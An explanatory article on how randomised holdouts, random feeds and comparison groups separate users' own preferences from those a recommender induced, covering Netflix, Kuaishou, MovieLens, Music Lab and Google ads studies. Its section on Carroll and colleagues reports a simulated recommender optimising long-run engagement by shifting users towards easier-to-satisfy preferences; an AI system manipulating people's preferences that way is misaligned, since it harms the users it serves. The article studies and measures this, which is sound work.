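# Randomised holdouts and untreated comparison groups for telling users' own preferences from those an algorithm induced

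## What a click can and cannot show about preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a person sees on a service with more material than anyone could look through, such as videos, songs, news stories or posts by friends. It uses records of what people clicked, watched, skipped or rated to estimate how likely each user is to respond to each item, and it puts the items with the highest estimates first. Much of what people watch now reaches them this way. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 80% for Netflix, whose subscribers watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

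A log of clicks partly shows what people want, but people click on what the system shows them, and months of such clicking may change what they want. An observed preference is what a user chooses, clicks, watches or rates, given what the system showed. An algorithm-induced preference is a difference in what a user wants that would not exist without earlier exposure to the algorithm, meaning what the system showed them. Companies and researchers run randomised experiments to separate the two. These experiments often include a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who do not get a feature that everyone else has.

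### The feedback loop

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a recommender as a system that repeatedly makes recommendations, collects users' responses and retrains on them. Its recommendations therefore affect the data it later learns from. Suppose the system guesses early on that someone likes cooking. It shows them more cooking videos, and some get clicks because they sit at the top of the screen. Those clicks then count as more evidence for the guess when the model is retrained. The log would look much the same whether the guess was right or somewhat wrong.

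Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, studied the feedback loop between recommendations and clicks in simulated communities of 100 users. Each user picked the item with the highest product of its apparent appeal to that user and a rank factor, which was its place in the list raised to the power −0.8. At tenth place the rank factor is about 0.16, so an item there had to look roughly six times as appealing as the top item to win the click. The loop made users behave more alike without a matching gain in the value they got from their choices. Users' underlying tastes never changed in this simulation, but the click log still drifted, so drift in a real log does not by itself show that anyone's taste has changed.

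A larger log does not help if the company collects it in the same way. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) recounts an earlier comparison of such logs with data from randomly chosen items, and reports that a new model trained or tested on a recommender's log correlates strongly with the model that produced the log. If the old model favoured popular items, users will appear to prefer popular items. Small initial leanings can also grow. In a simulation published by Facebook (2021), a user with some initial affinity for a rare kind of problematic content became steadily more likely to be recommended it.

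One remedy is to show people things at random. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) inserted random videos into the ordinary feeds of users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, for about two weeks in April and May 2022, without telling them. Each insertion replaced one recommended video with a draw from a pool of 7,583. The published data cover 27,285 users and 1,186,059 insertions. The system's estimate of a user's interests played no part in choosing these videos. But the users had already been watching Kuaishou's ranked feed, and they still had any tastes that feed had produced when they saw the random videos. Identifying those tastes requires a comparison with people who have a different viewing history.

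### Potential outcomes and comparison groups

Statisticians describe that comparison with potential outcomes. Let Y<sub>i</sub>(1) be the share of cooking videos in user i's viewing after six months with a ranked feed, and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) the share for the same user after six months without it. The effect on that user is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe it, because each user lives through only one of the two histories. Comparing people who opted for the ranked feed with people who avoided it is a poor substitute, as they probably differed to begin with. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything that came before it, including their liking for cooking and traits that no one thought to measure. The holdout's average can then stand in for the missing one:

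average Y in the ranked-feed group − average Y in the holdout ≈ average of Y(1) − Y(0)

The gap between the groups is an average, so it may hide some users who moved a great deal and others who moved the opposite way. Estimating the effect from this gap also requires that one user's outcome not depend on another user's assignment, a dependence known as interference. For example, the holdout might see a feed of popular videos, with popularity determined by the treated majority's clicks. If the majority then clicks on many more cooking videos, the holdout sees more of them too, and the gap understates the effect.

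The meaning of Y(0) depends on who is in the comparison group. Users who have never had the ranked feed make the strictest comparison, but they are hard to find because most services rank from the first visit. A company can create such a group by randomly withholding the ranked feed from some new accounts at sign-up. A withdrawal design instead takes the feature away from some existing users and compares them with users who keep it. This measures the effect of removing the feature. But because both groups have already used it, any taste it induced earlier is present in both and cancels out of the difference, at least until that taste begins to fade.

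Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* defines a holdout as a segment of users, typically 1 to 5%, permanently excluded from a feature or set of features. An ordinary A/B test compares two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. Its control group lasts only as long as the test, and its members then get the feature if it ships. Held-out users may still be exposed to a recommendation algorithm. In the Netflix experiment, which ran for 60 days from February to April 2025 with 8,559,252 subscribers, the control group kept the recommender as it was before the experiment, while the treatment group received each improvement on release. The held-out subscribers still had a personalised homepage and whatever history they already had with it.

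The improvements raised total viewing and shifted it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Aridor and colleagues interpret this with a model in which a subscriber's liking for each title stays fixed and a recommendation adds a constant bonus to the title that receives it. Under that assumption, the whole difference comes from exposure. The assumption may well be fair for 60 days, but comparing two groups while their feeds still differ cannot test it.

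### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A video app randomly assigns new accounts to a ranked feed or to a holdout with a plainer feed, and the groups are large enough that chance differences can be ignored. After six months, cooking videos make up 30% of views under the ranked feed and 20% in the holdout. Then, for a few days, both groups choose from the same set of randomly selected videos.

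| Share of views going to cooking | On the group's usual feed | On the same random menu |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-feed group | 30% | 24% |
| Holdout | 20% | 20% |

Because users were randomised, we know the ranked feed caused the 10-point gap in the first column. On the common menu both groups face identical choices, so the 4 points that remain must reflect a change in the users themselves. The other 6 points disappeared when the ranked feed was removed, so they came from exposure. Google used the same kind of post-period comparison to measure what people learn from search ads.

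The split depends on how much cooking the ranked-feed group would have watched on the holdout's usual feed, which nobody observed. The calculation assumes 24%, which is right only if that feed resembled the random menu. The holdout's steady 20% is consistent with this assumption but doesn't prove it, since two quite different menus can yield the same share. Suppose the holdout's usual feed was a popularity chart with few cooking videos that appealed to newly keen cooks, and the ranked-feed group's share on it would have been only 22%. Then 2 points would carry over with the person to that feed, and 8 would come from exposure.

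The figure is also only "about 4" because the two parts may not simply add up. Someone who has taken to cooking may enjoy a feed full of it more than a newcomer would. The app could check by showing some holdout users feeds copied from the ranked-feed group. If their cooking share went straight to 26%, adding would be reasonable. The ranked-feed group has also just lost something it was used to, while the holdout group has barely noticed a change. A few days of annoyance or curiosity could raise or lower the 24%.

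Companies can measure the effect of exposure separately. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight arms of about 1 million users each. Netflix assigned each arm a category, such as films or unscripted shows, and replaced randomly chosen recommendations from outside that category with titles from inside it. This measures how viewing changes when a title appears more often. To test whether any effect on viewers lasts, a company would then have to offer all the arms the same selection of titles.

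Both groups must see the same menu because the system has changed as well as the users. After six months it holds different data on the two groups, so it would serve them different videos if both returned to a personalised feed. A lasting gap between the groups could then come from system learning, a change in what the algorithm shows because of data from past treatment, rather than from user learning, a lasting change in how a person responds. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) attributes a persistent rise in engagement after a temporary campaign to system learning.

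### Discovery, habit and taste

The 4 points measure behaviour, which quite different changes in the user could explain. The user may have discovered good cooking videos, which they would always have enjoyed but had never come across. They may have formed a habit, and now tap on cooking videos out of routine while enjoying them no more than people in the holdout do. Or their taste may have changed, so that they get more from the same video than they would have without the six months.

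A discovered liking, a habit and a change in taste all fit the definition of an algorithm-induced preference if "wants" in that definition means only "would pick from this menu". On a stricter reading, only the change in taste does. Most people would call a discovered liking the user's own, and clicks made out of habit probably overstate how much the user wants the thing.

Randomisation cannot show whether discovery, habit or a change in taste produced the 24%. It ensures that the groups were alike at the start, but all three arise later, in the same group, and any of them can produce that figure. Separating them takes other measurements. If discovery explains the gap, the holdout should catch up soon after someone shows its members a few good cooking videos. If habit explains it, the gap should shrink once something breaks the routine, and the two groups should give similar ratings to a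 video that researchers ask them to watch. If tastes changed, those ratings should differ. None of these tests is conclusive, because an acquired taste can also fade with disuse, and people may rate something higher merely because it is familiar.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran an experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film-recommendation site. They asked users what they expected of films they had not seen, before and after the site recommended some of them. When users had been very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectation towards the site's own prediction. This could be because the recommendation helped users discover what they would like, or because they simply deferred to the prediction on the screen.

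Aridor and colleagues also describe a feedback loop on the user's side. A person who watches one film learns something about similar films, which makes those films a safer choice next time. A user can therefore watch a run of cooking videos without any change in taste.

### Why no baseline feed is neutral

The holdout's 20% is the level of interest in cooking that six months of one particular baseline feed produced, the baseline being whatever feed the comparison group sees instead of the ranked one. It isn't a natural level, because every baseline feed has to put something first. A popularity feed puts what most users like first. A chronological feed, the baseline in the experiments on Facebook and Instagram, shows more from accounts that post often. A random feed shows topics in proportion to their share of the catalogue, so if creators upload cooking videos because the ranked feed rewards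 them, the random feed shows more cooking too.

Even random selection requires choosing a pool to draw from. The Kuaishou pool was a sample of 7,583 videos from which Gao and colleagues had removed advertisements and other spam, while the ordinary recommendations in the same dataset span about 32 million videos. Users of an app with no recommendations would still rely on search, friends' suggestions and whatever the front page featured.

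A claim that the algorithm induced a preference is a comparison with a particular other feed over a particular period. With a different baseline, the estimated effect can shrink or change sign. For example, a ranked feed may raise interest in cooking relative to a random feed, but lower it relative to a feed of the most popular posts in a month when many people are baking bread.

### The "natural preference shifts" proposal

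In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worried that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period gains by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They thought the ideal comparison was a user with direct access to all content and the capacity to take it in. No such user exists, so they used a recommender that shows random selections as their baseline. They call the way a user's preferences would evolve under it "natural preference shifts", and they built their measure on that baseline.

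The measure works as follows. At each step t the user has preferences u<sub>t</sub>, a list of numbers, and picks an item x<sub>t</sub>, also a list of numbers. The value of the item to the user is the product x<sub>t</sub>·u<sub>t</sub>. The distance between the shifts under a recommender π and the natural shifts is

D = Σ<sub>t</sub> E[ x<sub>t</sub>·u<sub>t</sub><sup>π</sup> − x<sub>t</sub>·u<sub>t</sub><sup>random</sup> ]

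where x<sub>t</sub> is always the item picked under π. In words: take what the user chose with the recommender, value it by the preferences the user now has, then value it again by the preferences the same user would have had after a random feed. A large gap means that the user has come to enjoy things that this other self would not care for.

A log of choices contains neither users' own preferences nor those an algorithm induced. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a rule linking preferences to choices, under which an item's chance of being picked rises exponentially with its value to the user. They train a neural network on past sequences of menus and choices to output a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The rule converts this into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what users did. To predict how preferences would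 change under a different recommender, they draw a menu from it, simulate the user's choice, add both to the history, and repeat. Because the old system has already influenced existing users, a variant first estimates the preferences each user started with. The model thus substitutes for a missing holdout, and its predictions about users under a random feed are extrapolations. Carroll and colleagues expect it to work better when many different recommenders generated the log.

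The researchers tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each. The table gives the value of the users' choices under three sets of preferences. For these results, the recommenders were trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
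| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scores highest on the measure companies normally use and lowest on the other two. Adding the penalty reduces engagement by about 30%, and users end up with things they would also have valued under both their initial preferences and those they would have developed with a random feed.

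The results are weaker when the learned model has to do the scoring, as it would on a real service. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it scored the unpenalised long-run system at 2.05 by random-feed preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. An error of that size is tolerable for choosing between two recommenders, but too large for deciding whether 4 points or 6 stay with the person.

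In the simulation, the random feed also shifted preferences, but towards the opposite end from the engagement-driven systems, so part of the measured distance comes from the baseline itself.

Carroll and colleagues could check their method against true preferences only in a simulation, because no one can look up a real person's true preferences. The simulated users follow a theory from economics in which people adjust their preferences towards what is convenient, and they designed the environment so that a long-run recommender could gain from manipulating users. The simulation shows that the measure can detect the kind of manipulation they built in. When they wrote, no one had yet measured how much real recommenders manipulate users.

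Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) discussed the baseline more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that influence must be defined relative to something, and they choose how the person's evaluations would have evolved if the system had done nothing. They concede that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. They also object that a system judged against people's natural shifts gets no credit for helping them improve on those shifts, and may still have an incentive to influence them. They left work with real human data for the future.

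No one seems to have since run a direct test on real users, with one group kept on a random feed long enough for preferences to change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reviews attempts to learn preference change from data, then takes a theoretical approach. In *More of the Same?* (2025), Kasangu, Starke and Trattner gave 166 people news feeds that either matched or departed from their earlier choices, and found no significant change in their liking for 12 topics over 48 hours. The study had no random feed for comparison. Participants also answered the second topic survey before they saw the feed that differed between the groups, so the result shows how stable stated interests are over two days, not how either feed affected them.

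## Random scores, song charts and film recommendations

An experiment can also randomise something smaller than a whole feed, such as a predicted rating, a download count or a film's place in a list. These experiments may last an hour or a few months. Because only one thing varies, it is easier to tell whether people came to like different things, learned something about the items, or only gave a different answer when asked.

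### Predicted ratings that researchers had altered

Many services show users a predicted rating for an item and later ask them to rate it. If the prediction pulls the user's rating towards it, the service is partly collecting its own predictions. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which people who have to produce a number tend to start from one they have just seen and adjust too little.

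Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested for anchoring in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Their earlier paper in the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl) appears to describe the same experiments and gives the group sizes and averages.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a sitcom that was new to them and rated it from one to five stars. Most also read that a recommender system had predicted they would give the show either 4.5 or 1.5 stars, numbers the researchers had made up. Some viewers saw the number before the episode, and some saw it after the episode but before giving their own rating. Others saw it before the episode with a warning that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative.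 Each group had between 28 and 31 members.

| When and how viewers saw the score | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, with the warning | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

A control group that saw no score gave the episode 3.22.

A score shown after the episode could not have changed what viewers expected or how they watched, yet it moved their ratings almost as much as a score shown beforehand. The researchers found no significant difference between the two timings and concluded that the anchor probably acts while people are working out their answer. That is hard to dispute for viewers who saw the score afterwards, but seeing it first might also have slightly affected how people experienced the episode, and groups of about 30 are too small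 to rule that out.

With the warning, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. So people gave weight to a number when they thought a competent system had produced it, rather than drifting towards any number on the screen. This is sensible for someone who isn't sure how to rate an episode, but here the number contained no information.

The second experiment replaced the invented scores with real predictions. The researchers trained a recommender on ratings from the first experiment and had it choose a show for each of 197 new participants. Each participant then saw the true prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Those who saw the raised score rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction on average, and those who saw the lowered score rated it 0.12 below. Showing the true prediction made no difference,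 with ratings averaging 0.13 stars above it among people who saw it and 0.14 above it among those who saw no prediction.

The third experiment used jokes because one person can rate dozens of them in a sitting. Its 61 participants rated 50 jokes, then rated another 50, most of which came with predictions that the researchers had shifted by −1.5 to +1.5 stars. Slides by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, *Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*, give an average slope of 0.35, so raising the displayed prediction by one star raised the participant's own rating by about a third of a star. The relationship was linear over the whole range. The television experiments imply a smaller effect, of 0.23 stars per star in the first (0.70 divided by the three-star difference between the scores) and 0.17 in the second.

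If a recommender overestimates how much a user likes something by one star, the user's rating would be between a sixth and a third of a star too high. The recommender would look more accurate than it is and would then retrain on the inflated rating.

These experiments are good evidence that a displayed score changes what people report. Whether it also changes what they like depends partly on what a rating is. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, a related study, treats the rating as a distorted report of a preference and tries to remove the distortion by computation. The 2013 article describes the preference as "constructed", meaning that the person forms it while answering, so there would be no earlier, truer rating for the score to distort.

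The main objection to reading the result as a change in taste is that the experiments ended once participants gave their ratings. If someone had offered them a second episode a week later, with no score on display, a real change in liking should have led more people in the high-score group to accept. If the scores had changed only what people reported, acceptance would not have differed between the groups. Participants also gave up nothing by awarding stars, so they may have rated without much thought.

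### From stars to prices

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), by the same four researchers, addresses part of that objection with three experiments on buying digital songs. In the first, participants saw ratings of one to five stars beside certain songs and believed that a system had calculated them from their past preferences, but the researchers had assigned the stars at random. Participants could listen to samples before stating the most they would pay for each song.

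Each extra star raised that price by 12% to 17% on average, according to an article by the researchers on The Lowdown Blog (2018). The Carlson School, the University of Minnesota's business school, puts the increase at 10% to 15%. People have more reason to consider what a song is worth to them when they name a price than when they give a star rating, so carelessness is a less likely explanation here.

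But a random score could also change what people will pay for a song without changing their taste. Someone deciding whether to buy a song does not yet know how much they will enjoy it. If they believe that a system predicts their taste accurately, a five-star rating gives them reason to expect more enjoyment and to pay more. They would be acting reasonably on false information.

In the second experiment, the researchers added errors to real predictions and found similar effects. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample immediately before naming a price, which should have made them less uncertain, but the recommendations still affected the prices they named. A short sample leaves some doubt about whether a listener will still enjoy the song after many plays, so information may still be part of the explanation. A price given in the same session as the score also cannot show whether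 the buyer would value the song more a month later.

### Songs with and without a download count

On most services, the number beside an item comes from other users, who saw a number too. In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts gave several groups of listeners the same songs and let each group build its own chart (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006).

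The researchers set up a website with 48 songs by little-known bands and drew 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site popular with teenagers. Visitors could play any song, rated it after listening, and could then download it for free. The site randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, which saw only the names of the songs and bands, or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in a world also saw how many times earlier members of that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, and visitors could not see the counts from other worlds.

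The independent group was the untreated comparison group. Nobody in it knew what anyone else had chosen, so the researchers used a song's share of that group's downloads to measure how much the song appealed to this kind of listener. Listeners were assigned at random, so if social influence had no effect, every world's chart should have matched the independent group's, apart from chance differences.

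The charts differed from it in two ways. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and approaches 1 when a single song has them all. Popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. The worlds also disagreed with one another about which songs were the popular ones. If m<sub>ij</sub> is song i's share of the downloads in world j, the unpredictability of that song is

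u<sub>i</sub> = the average of |m<sub>ij</sub> − m<sub>ik</sub>| over all pairs of worlds j and k

Some disagreement would arise by chance even among listeners who ignored the counts. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly split the independent group into two random halves and compared them. The worlds differed from one another more than these halves did.

They ran the experiment twice with different layouts. In the first, the songs appeared at random positions in a grid, with the counts beside them. In the second, participants in the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. The ranked column made the influence stronger, and both inequality and unpredictability rose.

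Appeal still mattered, as the songs that the independent group judged best seldom did badly and those it judged worst seldom did well. Almost any result was possible for the rest. The magazine article *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (Watts, 2007) gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only a 50% chance of finishing in a world's top five.

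Keeping the worlds apart prevented interference between them. Within a world, one visitor's download changed the count that the next visitor saw, so visitors to the same world were not independent observations. With a single world, the researchers would have seen which song won but not whether it would win again. The drawback is that thousands of listeners produced only eight separate histories in each version of the experiment.

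*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to play a song from the decision to download it after playing it. The counts and the song's position affected which songs people played. Once someone had listened, the count made no material difference to whether they downloaded the song, and listeners judged what they heard much as the independent group did. Most of the charts' effect was therefore a change in exposure and information, which can lead someone to discover a song they would always have liked, rather than a change in taste.

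Downloads in the independent group measure the appeal of the whole listing, including its title, because that group also had to choose what to play, with only the names to go on. A good song with a dull title would have drawn few listeners and so few downloads. Downloads per listener, which the reanalysis used, come closer to measuring the appeal of the music, although people who choose to play a song because of its title may not be typical listeners.

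In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether a chart that has gone wrong would correct itself, given more time. They let a chart form among their 12,207 participants, then showed later visitors an inverted version in which the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered in the long run, but people downloaded fewer songs overall than they did with a true chart. A service that looked only at its own download log would have mistaken the false popularity of most songs for demand.

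### What people expected of films they had not seen

Trying a film takes an evening, much longer than trying a song, so people rely more on their expectations when choosing films. Aridor and colleagues recorded these expectations in their MovieLens experiment. MovieLens does not show films, so its users watch them elsewhere.

The researchers randomised films within each user's list. They took the 750 unseen films that the site predicted a user would rate highest and divided them into sets of three with neighbouring ranks. Within each set, they randomly assigned one film to be eligible for recommendation, one to be reserved for surveys and one to be a control. The three resulting groups of 250 films therefore had similar predicted ratings for that user.

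For about six months in 2021, returning users received a survey about ten films. It showed each film's title and poster but no predicted rating, and users who had not seen the film stated the rating they expected to give it and how certain they were. The home page then displayed eight "top picks" from the films eligible for recommendation. The surveys also covered some of these films, both before and after the site had recommended them. The main analysis includes 1,006 users.

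A survey that lists a film reminds users that it exists or introduces them to it, so comparing survey-only films with control films isolates that effect. A recommendation adds the site's endorsement, its predicted rating and a link to details. The table compares viewing of films that appeared in a survey or recommendation with viewing of their matched films.

| Group of films | Watched, by the stricter measure | Watched, by the looser measure |
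|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Survey only | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Recommended | 3.2% | 3.6% |

The looser measure counts any film a user newly rated, while the stricter one requires evidence that the user watched the film recently, such as an earlier answer that they had not seen it. Reminding people of a film added 1.1 percentage points by the looser measure and 0.2 by the stricter. The surveys probably prompted some users to rate films they had seen years before, which would inflate the looser figure. Recommending a film added more than reminding people of it on both measures.

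The surveys can be used to check whether the extra effect of a recommendation comes from information. Users who had been very unsure about a film became more certain and moved towards the site's prediction, but users on average did not. For a user at the top of the uncertainty scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the published coefficients imply that a recommendation reduced uncertainty by about 0.02 and brought the expected rating about 0.05 stars closer to the prediction.

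Those shifts look too small to explain the viewing. In the same data, an extra star of expected rating is associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of watching, and going from the lowest to the highest uncertainty is associated with a fall of about 3 points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the shifts would raise the chance of watching by about 0.1 points for the most uncertain users, whereas recommendation raised it by 1.2 points for the surveyed films. But the second survey recorded expectations only for films still unseen, so it would often have missed a large rise in expectations because the user had already watched the film. Aridor and colleagues call their test conservative for this reason. The surveys support the idea that recommendations inform people, but they don't show how much of the extra viewing this explains.

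Clicks give further evidence of an information effect. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user would open its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. Survey-only films showed no such rise. Users who opened the page became more certain, and their expected ratings moved about 0.19 stars closer to the prediction. However, users chose which pages to open, and people already warming to a film are probably more likely to look it up.

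The experiment separates the effect of reminding users of a film from the effect of recommending it more cleanly than it separates informing users from persuading them, since users who merely deferred to the predicted rating would also have moved their expected ratings towards it. One check is to compare users' expected ratings with the ratings they gave after watching, and on average the two matched. But MovieLens displays its predicted ratings on the home page. If those predictions act as anchors, as the altered scores did in the laboratory, they could raise both the expected and the later rating, and the two would agree even for a film whose predicted rating was too high.

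Recommended films also appeared on the home page, where a user could click through to the trailer, while the survey didn't let users click on anything. Some of what looks like an effect of information may therefore come from more exposure or easier access.

The design also cannot detect a general change in taste, because it compares three groups of films for the same person. If six months of top picks had made someone fonder of science fiction, they would also have become more likely to watch science fiction from the control group, and the change would largely have cancelled out of the comparison. Detecting it would have required randomising people as well as films.

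### How much Netflix viewing depends on recommendations

Netflix can observe viewing directly, and on a far larger scale. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, by five researchers then at Netflix and an academic whom the company paid as a contractor, estimates how much of that viewing Netflix's recommendations cause. The estimates come from a statistical model of ordinary viewing by about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in February and March 2025, when they could choose from about 7,000 titles. The paper uses the eight randomised arms to check these estimates.

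The model assumes that each day a subscriber watches one title or nothing. The appeal of title j to subscriber i is

u<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i</sub>·B<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> (if Netflix recommends the title) + a random term

where A<sub>i</sub> is a list of numbers describing the subscriber's current taste, B<sub>j</sub> is a matching list for the title, and β<sub>j</sub> is a bonus that depends on where on the home page the title appears. The chance of watching a title rises exponentially with its appeal, by the same kind of rule that Carroll and colleagues used. A neural network computes A<sub>i</sub> from everything the subscriber watched earlier in the data, so taste can change from day to day.

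The bonus is difficult to estimate because Netflix recommends crime dramas to people who like them and would watch more of them anyway. The recommender varies its choices somewhat at random in order to learn, and the researchers rely on this variation. They assume that once the model accounts for the system's data on a subscriber and a title, the remaining differences in what it recommends are as good as random.

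Once the researchers have estimated the bonus, they can use the model to predict how likely any subscriber is to watch a title with and without a recommendation. They then divide up the difference, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| Chance of watching a title | Not recommended | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average subscriber | 1% | 3% |
| Subscribers to whom Netflix recommends it | 10% | 25% |

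Subscribers to whom Netflix chose to recommend a title are 24 percentage points more likely to watch it after seeing the recommendation than an average subscriber who has not seen it. Of those 24 points, 9 arise because the chosen subscribers were already more interested in the title (10 − 1), which the researchers call selection. Another 2 are the recommendation's effect on an average subscriber (3 − 1), which they call exposure. The remaining 13 arise because the recommendation had a larger effect on the chosen subscribers than on the average one (15 − 2), which they call targeting.

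On the real data, the model attributes 51.3% of the difference to selection, 6.8% to exposure and 41.9% to targeting. So about half of the difference would remain if Netflix withdrew the recommendation. Recommending a title to an average subscriber roughly triples the chance that they watch it, but that chance starts so low that the gain is small. Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. The biggest hits appeal to nearly everyone, and the smallest titles may have too few potential viewers for the system to find.

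The model cannot test whether "targeting" picks out subscribers who are more easily influenced, because it gives everyone the same bonus for a given title in a given place. In the invented table, the recommendation roughly triples the odds of watching for both groups, which raises the probability by 2 percentage points for someone who starts at 1% and by 15 points for someone who starts at 10%. If some people follow recommendations more readily than others, the true split would be different.

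The researchers also used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix filled the same home page slots using three simpler methods. The first picks titles at random, and the second shows everyone the most popular titles. The third, matrix factorisation, describes users and titles with short lists of numbers learned from past choices, and represents the kind of system Netflix used about ten years earlier. Engagement here is the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. The concentration index is the sum of the squares of all titles' viewing shares, so it rises when a few titles account for most of the viewing.

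| Replacement for the current recommender | Engagement | Concentration index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

By this estimate, subscribers would keep 84% of their engagement with random recommendations. They could still search and use the row for continuing a series they had started. Matrix factorisation, the older personalised method, would recover 12 of the 16 points lost. The current system's advantage over it is more in variety than in engagement, since both matrix factorisation and the popularity list would concentrate viewing on far fewer titles.

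No subscribers experienced these changes. The researchers think their estimates of the losses are probably too low, because the bonus includes people's trust in the current system, and people would trust a random one less. But they used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation, which may exaggerate the current system's advantage.

The eight-arm experiment is the main reply to the worry that the model mistakes existing taste for the effect of a recommendation. When Netflix showed some titles less often, their viewers had to go somewhere else, to another title or away from Netflix. The researchers measured this with a diversion ratio:

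diversion to title k = viewing gained by title k ÷ total viewing lost by the titles shown less

If the titles shown less lost 100 viewings and one series gained 5, the diversion to that series would be 0.05. The researchers fitted the model to the control arm alone and used it to predict the diversion ratios in the eight treated arms. The correlation between the predicted and observed ratios was 0.86. They also re-estimated the recommendation bonuses from part of the randomised data and got similar values.

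The model did well on this demanding test of how viewers move between titles, but the test does not measure the three-way split directly. The experiment also changed the titles' visibility only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, so predicting the effect of an entirely random home page still requires extrapolating far beyond what was tested.

The split also reveals little about where subscribers' tastes came from. If someone came to like crime dramas because Netflix recommended them for years, the model treats that viewing history as taste and counts the resulting viewing as selection. Its estimate of what people would have watched anyway therefore removes only the current recommendation and leaves the effects of earlier ones in place. Because taste in the model depends on viewing history, the model could in principle trace how a recommended title affects later choices within the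 35 days, but the published split does not separate that effect. To measure the influence of earlier years' recommendations, Netflix would need to compare subscribers after a period in which they had randomly received different recommendations.

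## How Google measured what users learn from search ads

Google showed randomly chosen users different search ads for months, then checked whether they responded differently to the same ads. Users who keep seeing irrelevant ads may stop looking at them, which Google's employees call ads blindness, and users who find ads useful may look at them more often, which they call ads sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured these changes in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a summary of their conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term*.

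Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could not measure users' learning by running an ordinary A/B test for several months and watching how the gap between the groups changed. The gap also changes for reasons unrelated to learning, such as seasonal shifts in what people search for and Google's updates to the rest of its ad system. Learning effects are often so small that a slight shift in the immediate effect of the new ads can hide them. A statistical model could not correct for this because there were too many possible causes and no good way to predict which of them would alter the gap. The results would also have depended too heavily on the model's assumptions to justify important business decisions, so the researchers changed the experiment instead.

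### Two ways to isolate learning

The figures in this example are invented. Setting A shows the usual ads, and setting B shows more ads of lower quality. The table gives ad clicks per 1,000 searches after three months.

| What users see today | After three months of A | After three months of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 |
| B | 120 | 108 |

Let c(today, past) be the number in each cell, so that c(B, A) is 120. An ordinary A/B test compares c(B, B) with c(A, A) and shows 8 extra clicks. Those 8 clicks combine a gain of 20 from showing more ads (120 − 100) with a loss of 12 because users have learned to ignore them (108 − 120).

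The post-period comparison removes the immediate effect by ending the treatment. Once the three months are over, Google shows setting A to both groups and compares their clicks:

learning = [c(A, B) − c(A, A)] ÷ c(A, A) = (90 − 100) ÷ 100 = −10%

An A/A test gives both groups the same treatment. Google normally uses these tests to look for faults, since a gap between the groups suggests that something is wrong with the experiment. In a post-period, however, Google uses the gap to measure what users learned during the treatment. Google also runs an A/A test before the treatment starts, to check that the groups behave alike.

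The drawback is that experimenters can't measure what users have learned until the treatment ends, which may take months. Users may also begin to unlearn once the ads change back, so a long post-period would understate the learning.

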